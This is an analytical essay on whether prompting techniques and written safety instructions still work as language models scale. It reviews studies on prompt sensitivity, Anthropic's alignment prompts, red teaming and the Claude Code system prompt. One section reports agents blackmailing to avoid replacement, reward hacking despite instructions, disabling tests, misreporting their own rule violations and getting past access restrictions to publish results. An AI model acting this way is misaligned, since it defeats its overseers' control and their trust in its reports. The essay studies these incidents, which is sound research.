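Trying many prompts helps most when small changes in a prompt make a large difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied changes that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, spacing, or what separates the word "Answer" from the text after it. They tested models on 53 tasks, keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. With ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. In one case, changing the format moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by 76 points. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) didn't remove the effect.

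The choice of format could even change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. A format that suited one model also often did not suit another. A prompt's success can therefore come partly from an accidental fit between its format and a model, which is not really knowledge about the task. Sclar and colleagues recommended that papers report a range of scores over plausible formats.

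Later work suggests that some of this sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt. They compared a common way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which takes the option the model gives the highest probability, with letting the model write an answer and having another language model judge whether it matched the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Sclar and colleagues also mostly used a probability method, so some of the differences they found may have the same cause.

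Rigid scoring is only part of the explanation. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right with some versions of the prompt and wrong with others. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, which kept the average stable, but someone who needs the answer to one particular question can't rely on that average.

Judges can be sensitive to wording as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. One model chose the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other did so on seven. This does little to undermine the results of Hua and colleagues, because ten questions is a very small sample and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a known solution.

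The best evidence that more capable models are stable across prompts comes from a test with clear answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, and another demanded a single letter. A third told the model to act as an expert instructor, identify the premises and conclusions, and eliminate each wrong answer in turn. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between prompts, and statistical tests confirmed that any difference was smaller than 2 points. But GPT-5 already scored 98.8% when just asked for the answer, which left almost no room for a better prompt to help. Two small models scored around 60% and also showed no significant differences, though their results were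 too noisy to rule out effects of more than 2 points.

Wording still matters when the task is less clear-cut. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose and rank 20 genes from the same borderline candidates, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two lists had almost nothing in common. Each prompt gave nearly the same list every time, so repeating one prompt would not have revealed the problem. Overly strict answer matching can't explain the difference either, because the same model chose different genes under each prompt.

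*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) found a similar effect when measuring how often small models' answers "collapse" under pressure from a prompt. Two people each wrote six scripts for applying pressure. Compared with a standard script, theirs lowered the average collapse rate by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights. For the Qwen model, individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 above it. Each figure is based on only 23 to 37 questions, but a researcher who had written just one script could have reached a quite different conclusion about how easily these models' answers collapse.

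*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats sensitivity to prompts as a well-documented problem, but the largest gaps it cites, of 76 and 45 points, come from Llama-2 models and are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. For strong models on questions with definite answers, wording now seems to matter much less than it did. There is no comparable evidence of stability for open-ended choices or behaviour under pressure, which are closer to what alignment researchers study.

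### What a paper would have to record

You can't tell from a finished prompt how much work went into it. *The Prompt Report* (2024) gives a rare account of that work. An experienced prompt engineer tried to get a model to recognise entrapment, a feature of suicidal crisis, in online posts. He had 121 labelled posts for developing the prompt and another 100 were kept for testing. After 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were correct with the share of relevant posts that the model found, had risen from 0 to 0.53. These figures overstate the improvement, since the first prompt scored 0 only because the model didn't return its answers in a usable format.

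Most papers report much less. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading conferences. About 70% printed the exact prompt, but only 46.5% mentioned refining it, and 16% gave the exact version of the model. The study also surveyed reviewers for these conferences. Of the 89 whose answers it analysed, 29% considered it essential to report how authors refined their prompts, and another 52% considered it desirable. The survey's questions about reporting did not specifically cover hours of work or the labelled data used to choose a prompt.

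Several papers propose better records. Perez and colleagues ask authors to list every prompt they considered, explain how they chose among them, count the examples used for that choice as part of the method's data, and report how many times they ran the final test. They also warn against borrowing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) suggests a "prompt card", a structured summary of a prompt's goals, development and evaluation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows that researchers who use models to label texts for statistical analysis could reach false conclusions by picking among defensible prompts and models. It recommends choosing all the configurations in advance and reporting the results of each.

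A record of this kind for the hospital employee who wrote a prompt for sorting letters might look like this. The four hours and the score come from the earlier example, and the other details are newly invented.

| What to record | Entry | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, and whose | 4 hours, by someone who knows the departments | How much skilled work the prompt needed |
| Prompts tried | 20, all saved | How much choice there was |
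| Labelled data used for choosing | 100 sorted letters | How much data a rival method should also receive |
| Data for the final test | None; the score of 72% comes from the same 100 letters | Whether the score includes the luck of selection |
| Borrowed material | A template from another hospital, tuned on 300 letters | Whose earlier work and data the prompt relies on |

With this record, a reader can check the claim that the prompt raised accuracy from 55% to 72%. If all 20 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring one would look about 9 points better than it was, on average, which is more than half of the 17-point gain. A test on letters the employee had not used would show how much of the gain was real.

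## Does the same written prompt align larger models better?

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that simple prompts often improved the behaviour of large models more than that of small ones, as one would hope of a method that carries over from one model to the next. But the benefit disappeared when people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. More recent tests of agents show that a model can also break an instruction it has been given.

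### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how far prompting alone could make a model helpful, honest and harmless, their working definition of "aligned". They used base models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion (52B) weights. Base models don't necessarily answer questions, so the researchers began the prompt with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant gave polite, helpful and accurate replies. When a real person then asked something, the model continued in the same manner.

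Two of the paper's authors wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built its tests, and didn't optimise them for good scores. This largely avoids the hidden selection that made CLIP's prompts look better than they were. The prompt also contained little of what Sutton objects to, because it mostly showed a goal, namely what the team wanted from an assistant. It had no examples of the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

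In the main test, a model had to choose the better of two replies to a query. The authors wrote about 200 of these comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. They took the model's choice to be the reply a with the higher value of

log [P(a | q) / P(a)],

where P(a | q) is the reply's probability after the query q, and P(a) is its probability without the query. This is useful when one reply is much longer than the other. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. With it, accuracy was higher and improved more with size, even on harmlessness, which the conversations didn't illustrate.

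These results are encouraging but rough. With 50 comparisons and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. The paper also makes no attempt to separate good conduct from general ability. It calls the models' top scores on honesty a bit ironic, since the same models made things up in conversation.

### Toxicity, coding and human ratings

To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 opening phrases, half of them labelled toxic, 25 times each. An automatic detector scored the results. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity after the non-toxic openings. After the toxic ones, the reduction grew with model size and became large at about 13B parameters.

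However, the plain models were given only the phrase to continue, while the prompted models were also given a user's request for a non-toxic completion and the start of a reply promising a harmless one. The reduction therefore reflects both the conversations and the explicit request. It may grow with model size partly because larger models are better at doing what they are asked.

The researchers also checked whether the prompt made the models less capable, a loss they call an alignment tax. On two sets of Python programming problems, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. Here too the prompted version included extra text, in which the assistant began its reply by claiming to have already tested the function. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy, with no clear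 dependence on model size. Changing the format of the passages affected accuracy much more.

The researchers also paid people to compare replies from two models, and collected about 6,000 judgements. The raters preferred the larger model's reply more often, although they could barely distinguish the 13B model from the 52B one. Every model in this test had some form of the prompt, because a base model without one would not reliably keep to the format of a conversation. The ratings therefore can't show whether the prompt helps larger models more.

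A comparison with a shorter prompt comes closer to measuring that. Raters preferred the model prompted with all 14 conversations to the same model prompted with only one 56% of the time at 13B and 53% of the time at 52B. If anything, the extra 13 conversations helped the larger model less, though the difference is small and the raters were not very discerning.

Askell and colleagues described the effect as modest compared with the overall goal of alignment, and noted that methods designed to reduce toxicity can achieve much more. They suspected that a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of its training text. For example, a model imitating a helpful person might imply that it can book a flight, whereas an honest assistant would know that it can't. They also warned that prompting may not carry over as easily to models trained in other ways, such as with the reinforcement learning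 used for most current assistants.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

A 4,600-word prompt takes up space in the input and costs compute whenever the model uses it. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would have behaved with it. Let C be the prompt, X the text that follows, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training, whose weights are θ. Training tries to minimise the loss

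L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the choice of a single next token x, it is

Σ p₀(x | C) log [p₀(x | C) / p_θ(x)],

summed over all possible tokens.

Suppose there are only two possible next words, "certainly" and "no". With the prompt, the original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Without it, the probabilities are 40% and 60%, so the divergence at the start of training is

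0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33.

If training moves the unprompted probabilities to 70% and 30%, the divergence falls to about 0.03. It reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Context distillation trains a model to predict text as if the prompt came before it, whereas fine-tuning directly on the prompt would train it to predict the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on that list would teach it that such lists occur, but would not make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

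The researchers ran the prompted 52B model on ordinary text and Stack Exchange questions, and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each point. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities. This distillation worked about as well as prompting on many of the tests, but not all, and human raters preferred prompting about 53% of the time.

This procedure makes it harder to compare model sizes. A small distilled model learned from the 52B model's response to the prompt, so it could behave well even if it couldn't have made good use of the conversations themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse, the distilled prompt slightly improved the largest models, but this result doesn't show how well each model could use the prompt directly.

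Distillation also doesn't make the prompt scalable. Extra compute can bring the model closer to the behaviour that the prompt produced, but the loss doesn't reward improving on that behaviour.

### When users try to provoke harm

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested the same 14 conversations in a harder way, through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In the study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States talked to an assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of each conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7B, 13B and 52B weights.

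Each size came in four versions, two of which used a preference model trained on the crowdworkers' choices. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness.

| Version | How it worked | Were larger models harder to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one example conversation | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Base model with the 14 conversations | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the preference model selected the two least harmful | No clear trend, but hard to attack at every size |
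| Human feedback | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to get high scores from the preference model | Yes by the preference model's scores, but not by the attackers' ratings |

The prompted models were not significantly harder to attack than the plain ones. At 52B, the plain model even seemed slightly less harmful by the preference model's scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that these results conflict with those of Askell and colleagues, and suggest that the fixed phrases in the toxicity test were less adversarial than a live attacker.

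Another difference is that the toxicity test asked the prompted models for non-toxic text, which the conversations also encouraged, while the crowdworkers asked for harmful text. It's plausible that a model better at following the manner of a prompt is also better at following a user who wants something harmful, and that the two effects cancel out.

The plain model also had one example conversation, so the comparison measures only what the other 13 added, and those had made little difference to human raters in the earlier study. The result therefore doesn't show that prompting does nothing.

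The evidence that training on human feedback works better in larger models also has a weakness. The upward trend appears in the scores that the training was designed to maximise, but the attackers' ratings show no clear trend for any version. Those ratings are noisy, however. When reviewers rated some of the same conversations, their agreement with one another and with the attackers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lack of a trend for prompting is the more secure finding because it appears in both measures.

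### A request to avoid bias

The next Anthropic study, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), used a much shorter prompt and a cooperative user. The researchers tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion weights, all trained on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. They asked each question alone, then with a short request to avoid bias. The third time, the model also had to write out how it might avoid bias before answering.

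One test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi on Uber, and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A bias score of 0 means the model's wrong answers don't systematically follow stereotypes, and a score of 1 means they all do.

Without the request, models below 22B parameters had bias scores close to 0, and larger ones reached about 0.20. At 175B, the request reduced the bias score by about 43%. When the model also wrote out its reasoning first, the reduction was about 84%, but this used extra compute on every question, so the larger reduction isn't the effect of the text alone.

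Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to correct biased answers on request emerges at 22B parameters. But 22B is also the size at which bias first appears on BBQ. A smaller model could hardly have lowered its score even if it understood the request perfectly, so we can't tell from BBQ whether it did.

A second test, Winogender, avoids this problem. The researchers measured how closely a model's choice of "his", "her" or "their" for a worker followed the actual share of women in that occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. Asking the models to avoid gender stereotypes lowered it only in those of 22B and above. With the extra reasoning, the 175B model's correlation fell to almost 0, mostly because it used neutral pronouns. When the prompt instead gave the actual share of women and asked the model to match it, the correlation rose to nearly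 1. This is good evidence that larger models responded better to the meaning of the text, because all sizes started from a similar correlation and the largest model followed requests in opposite directions.

The third test shows that responding more strongly isn't always better. In the prompt, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class. The researchers varied only whether the student was Black or white, and added a request that race play no part. After 50 steps of training on human feedback, the 175B model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than white students. At about 600 steps it treated them equally, and at 1,000 steps it favoured Black students by 10 points.

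The effect of the request reversed even though its wording and the model's size stayed the same. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is better, since that depends on the context and the law. But a model that favours either group has not done what the professor asked.

The study didn't systematically vary the wording of its requests, and small changes might have given different results. 22B also isn't an established threshold, since *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) claims that smaller models have the ability too. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues from tests of models' behaviour and internal states that they are not morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively. A request may still change a model's answers even if the model has no deeper moral understanding.

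### A better prompt or a better reader?

If the same prompt produces a larger benefit on a larger model, the difference comes from how the model responds, because the text is the same. To find out whether one prompt is better than another, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and change the text.

Even a larger benefit doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads better. Let b be the share of cases in which a model behaves as intended without the prompt, and r the share of the remaining cases that the prompt corrects. If the prompt never makes a good answer worse, the final score is

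S = b + (1 − b)r,

and the gain from the prompt is

G = (1 − b)r.

Here are three invented models with the same prompt:

| Model | Good without the prompt (b) | Failures corrected (r) | Gain (G) | Final score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 10% | 4 points | 64% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30 points | 80% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 4.5 points | 99.5% |

The gain rises by 26 points from the small model to the medium model. If b had stayed at 60%, the gain would have been 24 points instead of 30, so part of the increase comes from the medium model behaving worse to begin with. Something similar may have happened with toxicity and BBQ, where larger models had more to correct. The gain almost disappears in the large model, even though it follows the prompt much better than the medium model does.

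The formula leaves out any harm the prompt does, such as lowering the small models' coding scores in Askell and colleagues' study. But it shows why a curve of gains alone can't measure how well models follow the prompt. Winogender is more informative about this because b was roughly constant and the researchers could change what they asked for.

These experiments support the claim that a prompt can be portable, at least across the models and friendly requests they covered. They don't show that it is scalable, because the improvement came from the larger models and not from compute spent on the prompt.

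### When an agent has read the rule

The quantity r combines understanding an instruction with acting on it. The two are hard to separate in a one-line answer about a taxi. They are easier to distinguish in agents, which can take many steps towards a goal that conflicts with the instruction.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies where blackmail could save them from replacement. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not eliminate it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in the same year that OpenAI's model o3 still exploited flaws in the scoring of some tasks after testers had asked it not to cheat. This is usually called reward hacking, which the American standards agency NIST describes as a problem of reinforcement learning in which a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high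 reward. An instruction not to cheat may therefore have to counteract behaviour the model learned in training.

Similar cases occurred in 2026. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a METR study in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole to complete its assignment, although the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then erased the evidence of how it had reached its answer. The study was probably METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These individual incidents show that explicit instructions can fail, but not how often.

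The way a user states the goal also affects whether an agent respects its constraints. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared two versions of each task, one that demanded a result and one that only gave the agent an incentive to achieve it. Some agents broke a constraint only when the result was mandatory. Less often, an agent broke the constraint only when given the incentive. The paper's explanation is that an explicit demand can trigger refusals the model learned in training, while a vaguer incentive may not. A safety instruction that works with one description of a task may therefore fail with another, even in the same model.

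*The Agent Knew* (2026) focused on violations that agents committed after reading the fact that should have stopped them. It tested four recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Violations after reading the decisive fact | False reports after such a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The agents that committed these violations had seen the information, but they may have forgotten it or misjudged its importance. The models all had between 20 and 30 billion weights, so the differences in their violation rates probably come from something other than size, such as training. The two models with the fewest violations were also the most likely to misreport them, so testing an instruction by asking the agent whether it complied could be misleading.

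The strongest current models resist direct pressure considerably better than open-weight models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), teammates pressed models to cut corners or do something unsafe. Frontier models passed at least 93% of the tests that measured whether they resisted this pressure and reported misconduct, while open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. This fits the idea that stronger models follow safety rules more reliably, though developers also trained the two groups differently.

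The remaining failures mostly occurred when a model decided that breaking a rule was harmless. In one coding task, a teammate switched off a faulty test that correct code could not pass, then asked for approval. Claude Opus approved the change three times, although its instructions prohibited any change to the tests. It always refused when switching off a check could have hurt someone.

If a model approves exceptions it considers sensible, a written prohibition works only as long as the model agrees that it applies, though some people might prefer such a colleague. In one medical task, for example, a surgeon asked the model to shock a patient while a guide wire was still in a vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. In 89% of their runs, however, they then ordered the wire removed so that they could give the shock, and the team's protocol prohibited that order too.

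### Old instructions and new abilities

An instruction can also seem to work because a model is unable to break it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, it found a way to improve the training of a small language model. It had been told to post the results only to the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions on outside access and made a public submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

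Earlier models had not found a way past the restrictions and gave up on the public submission. In the notation above, b was high for those models because they couldn't do what was prohibited, so their good record was not evidence that they had understood or accepted the limit. A more capable model given the same instruction could get past the restrictions. It could presumably read both sets of instructions, but it gave priority to the wrong one.

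OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions for longer helped them stay aligned for longer. Before restoring limited access, the company added a monitor that reviews a model's full sequence of actions and can pause the session if the model appears to be bypassing a user's constraint.

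## What becomes of prompting techniques when a stronger model arrives?

A safety rule states what someone wants, so people may still have to write it down for a more capable model. Many other prompting techniques make up for something a model does badly. When a stronger model does it well unaided, the technique stops helping and may even do harm. The evidence for this is clearest for step-by-step prompting and thinner for expert personas and long system prompts, because few people have published tests of the same prompt on successive models.

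### Thinking step by step

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that models solved more reasoning problems when the examples in a prompt included worked solutions, not just answers. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, required someone to write solutions for each kind of task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues replaced the solutions with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged on 12 sets of problems.

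Their method queried the model twice. The model first received the question and the sentence, and wrote out its reasoning. The second query repeated all of this and added a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Prompts with eight hand-written solutions scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

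The sentence didn't help with commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one way of asking for the final answer, but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. The apparent gain of 42 points came from a badly worded baseline. The gains in arithmetic were about the same with either wording.

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting worked best with the largest models, so it looked like a technique that would carry over to new models and help more as they improved.

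In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the question alone, the question with Kojima's sentence, or the question with up to 16 worked solutions from the dataset.

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with solutions from the dataset |
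|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a general model | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematical reasoning | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is good at reasoning | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The sentence was worth 14.1 points to Llama but only 2.3 points to each of the others. This is partly because a model that already gets 89% right can gain at most 11 points. But the sentence also corrected a smaller share of the errors. If it never made a right answer wrong, the share r from the earlier formula is the gain divided by the error rate without the sentence:

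- Llama: 14.1 / 32.7 ≈ 43%
- Qwen: 2.3 / 11.4 ≈ 20%
- Mathstral: 2.3 / 16.2 ≈ 14%

The errors a better model still makes may also be harder to correct, so these shares don't prove that the sentence has become useless.

One example shows the problem that the sentence used to fix. Asked how much water was left in a mixture of drinks, Llama immediately answered "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 in its explanation, and then abandoned it. Mathstral calculated before answering, without being asked to.

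The worked solutions still helped Llama but made the other two models worse. Pushkin and colleagues think that adapting to the style and format of the solutions distracts a model from the problem. But some of the lowest scores came from rigid marking. With one solution in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number. Pushkin and colleagues compare these prompts to hand-crafted features, and expect that models will eventually do better without even the short sentence. But in their own results, the sentence still helped all three models, though two of them only slightly.

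Stronger models have learned to reason before they answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, dates this change to OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024, which the company trained with reinforcement learning to try out strategies and notice their own mistakes. Every frontier model now reasons before answering, and users can often choose how much effort it uses. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

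In the notation S(c, h, m), Kojima's sentence worked by increasing c, because the model wrote more before answering, but the user couldn't control how much more. An effort setting gives the user that control, so it can scale over some range. This is close to the pattern Sutton describes, in which people discover a good way to solve problems and learning later does the job better. The human discovery still helped, because developers trained many of these models on worked solutions.

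Asking a reasoning model to think harder can now waste money. Huxiu's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026) reports on a workshop in which Lance Martin of Anthropic advised developers to delete phrases such as "think step by step" and "double-check your work". He had built a test from about 50 artificial customer-support tickets, added outdated instructions of this kind to the prompt, and switched from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. The switch reduced the cost and slightly improved the results, and removing the instructions then improved both further. The test was small, was run by the company that sells the model, and used instructions Martin had added himself, so it doesn't measure how much harm such instructions do in ordinary prompts.

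### Expert personas

Many people begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert programmer, you're making it worse* warned against this, citing a University of Southern California study. The study, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), is less one-sided than the article.

Hu and colleagues wrote 12 personas, including a mathematician, a writer and a safety monitor, each in three lengths. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. But on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safety training, the longest version of the safety monitor raised the share of attacks the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest version raised it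 by half as much.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the abilities come from. A model learns facts during its initial training on a large collection of text, and learns tone, format and refusals when developers later train it to follow instructions. A persona strengthens the behaviour learned in the later training and may interfere with what the model learned earlier. In one case, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when given a mathematician's persona.

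Some of the losses probably came from the model failing to answer in the required form, rather than from lost knowledge. With expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3% on MMLU, and from 77.3% to 21.8% on MMLU's social science questions. The last score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The result for programming is also weaker than TechRadar's headline suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the persona lowered the coding score from 7.40 to 6.75 out of 10, but the paper gives the second figure a margin of ±1.0, which is larger than the drop.

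Two of the models had been trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Personas improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, but a random persona worked about as well as the matching expert, so any extra text might have done the same. These two models refused almost no harmful requests, whichever persona they were given. According to Hu and colleagues, the reasoning training had destroyed the models' earlier safety training, so the safety monitor had nothing to strengthen.

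TechRadar doesn't mention that the models had only 7 to 8 billion weights. The law school test is better evidence about strong models. In that test, Ku found almost no difference between a plain request and a prompt that included an expert persona. So an expert persona probably makes little difference when a strong model answers questions with definite answers. A persona that describes a tone or a policy on refusals tells the model what someone wants, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it will stop being useful.

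### The Claude Code system prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case of a company removing old prompting techniques from a product. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

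For example, the old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" in code and allowed "one short line max". The new one tells Claude to write "code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match its "comment density, naming, and idiom". Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a strict rule that was sometimes wrong. Newer models are better at judging when complicated code needs a longer explanation.

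A simple formula shows why a rule like this can expire. Let b be the share of cases in which the model does the right thing by its own judgement, p the share in which following the rule is right, and f the share in which the model follows the rule. If f doesn't depend on the case, the gain from the rule is

G = f(p − b).

Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code with Shihipar, said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that some of the old instructions were true about 90% of the time. The other figures here are invented. An older model might be right in 70% of cases without such an instruction and follow it in 80%, so adding it would raise accuracy by 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 16 points. A newer model might be right in 97% of cases without the instruction and always follow it, so adding it would lower accuracy by 7 points.

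A wrong rule does more damage when a model follows instructions more faithfully, because f multiplies losses as well as gains. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with personas, which had larger effects, good and bad, on models trained more heavily to follow system prompts. Contradictory instructions may also have become more harmful. Shihipar found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Martin says older models often ignored one of two conflicting rules, while newer ones can get confused.

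Anthropic also removed the examples of tool use that early versions of the prompt gave Claude. Shihipar now thinks that examples restrict newer models to the possibilities shown. He prefers to design tools whose options make their use clear, such as a to-do list with the states "pending", "in_progress" and "completed".

The 80% reduction overstates how much hand-crafted knowledge the product has lost, because Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Its instructions on code review and verification went into skills, which are files that the agent opens only when it needs them, and its advice on using tools went into the tools' own descriptions.

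Anthropic reports no measurable loss, but its post gives neither scores nor the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how small a loss the evaluations could have detected. Suppose a company runs 500 tasks with each prompt and the agent succeeds in about 80% of them. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has one of about 2.5 if the runs are independent, so the company could miss a loss of 4 or 5 points.

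The evaluations also don't cover everything users care about. The programmer Simon Willison asked Wu whether the team was completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the product, and Wu said it wasn't. The team mainly measures whether Claude fixes bugs and passes tests. It is still building evaluations for behaviour by Claude that annoys users, such as suggesting that it's time to go to sleep, or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

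Wu says older models still receive the full prompt because only the newest ones have enough judgement to do without it. This is useful evidence about how prompts become outdated as models improve, since the same team, on the same product, keeps the text for one model and removes it for another. Martin's experiments suggest that cheaper models also need more help. When he moved his support tickets to Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, the results got worse, and changes to the prompt restored their quality.

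A shorter prompt isn't necessarily less work to write. Shihipar told Willison that shortening the prompt had taken "a bunch of evals", and one designated person must approve every change to it. The prompt became simpler, but h, the human time spent on it, may well have gone up.

Prompts haven't become steadily shorter with each model, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports Shihipar's account that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, later ones could use longer prompts, and the newest do better with short ones again. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that a developer had captured prompts of 15,225 characters for Opus 4.7, 4,467 for Opus 4.8 and 7,694 for Opus 5. By this count the prompt shrank by 71% and then grew by 72%, leaving it at about half its Opus 4.7 length. That is a smaller reduction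 than Anthropic's 80%, perhaps because the developer and the company counted different parts of the text or started from different versions.

### Do only instructions on method wear out?

The additions for Opus 5 were mostly about the scope of a task, reporting and corrections. This fits the hypothesis that instructions on method stop being useful as models improve, while instructions on what people want persist or grow. The formula gives a reason to expect this. A good enough model will eventually do better without a rule about method, because such a rule is right in only some cases. Following an accurate statement of what people want can't make things worse, since it is right in every case (p = 1).

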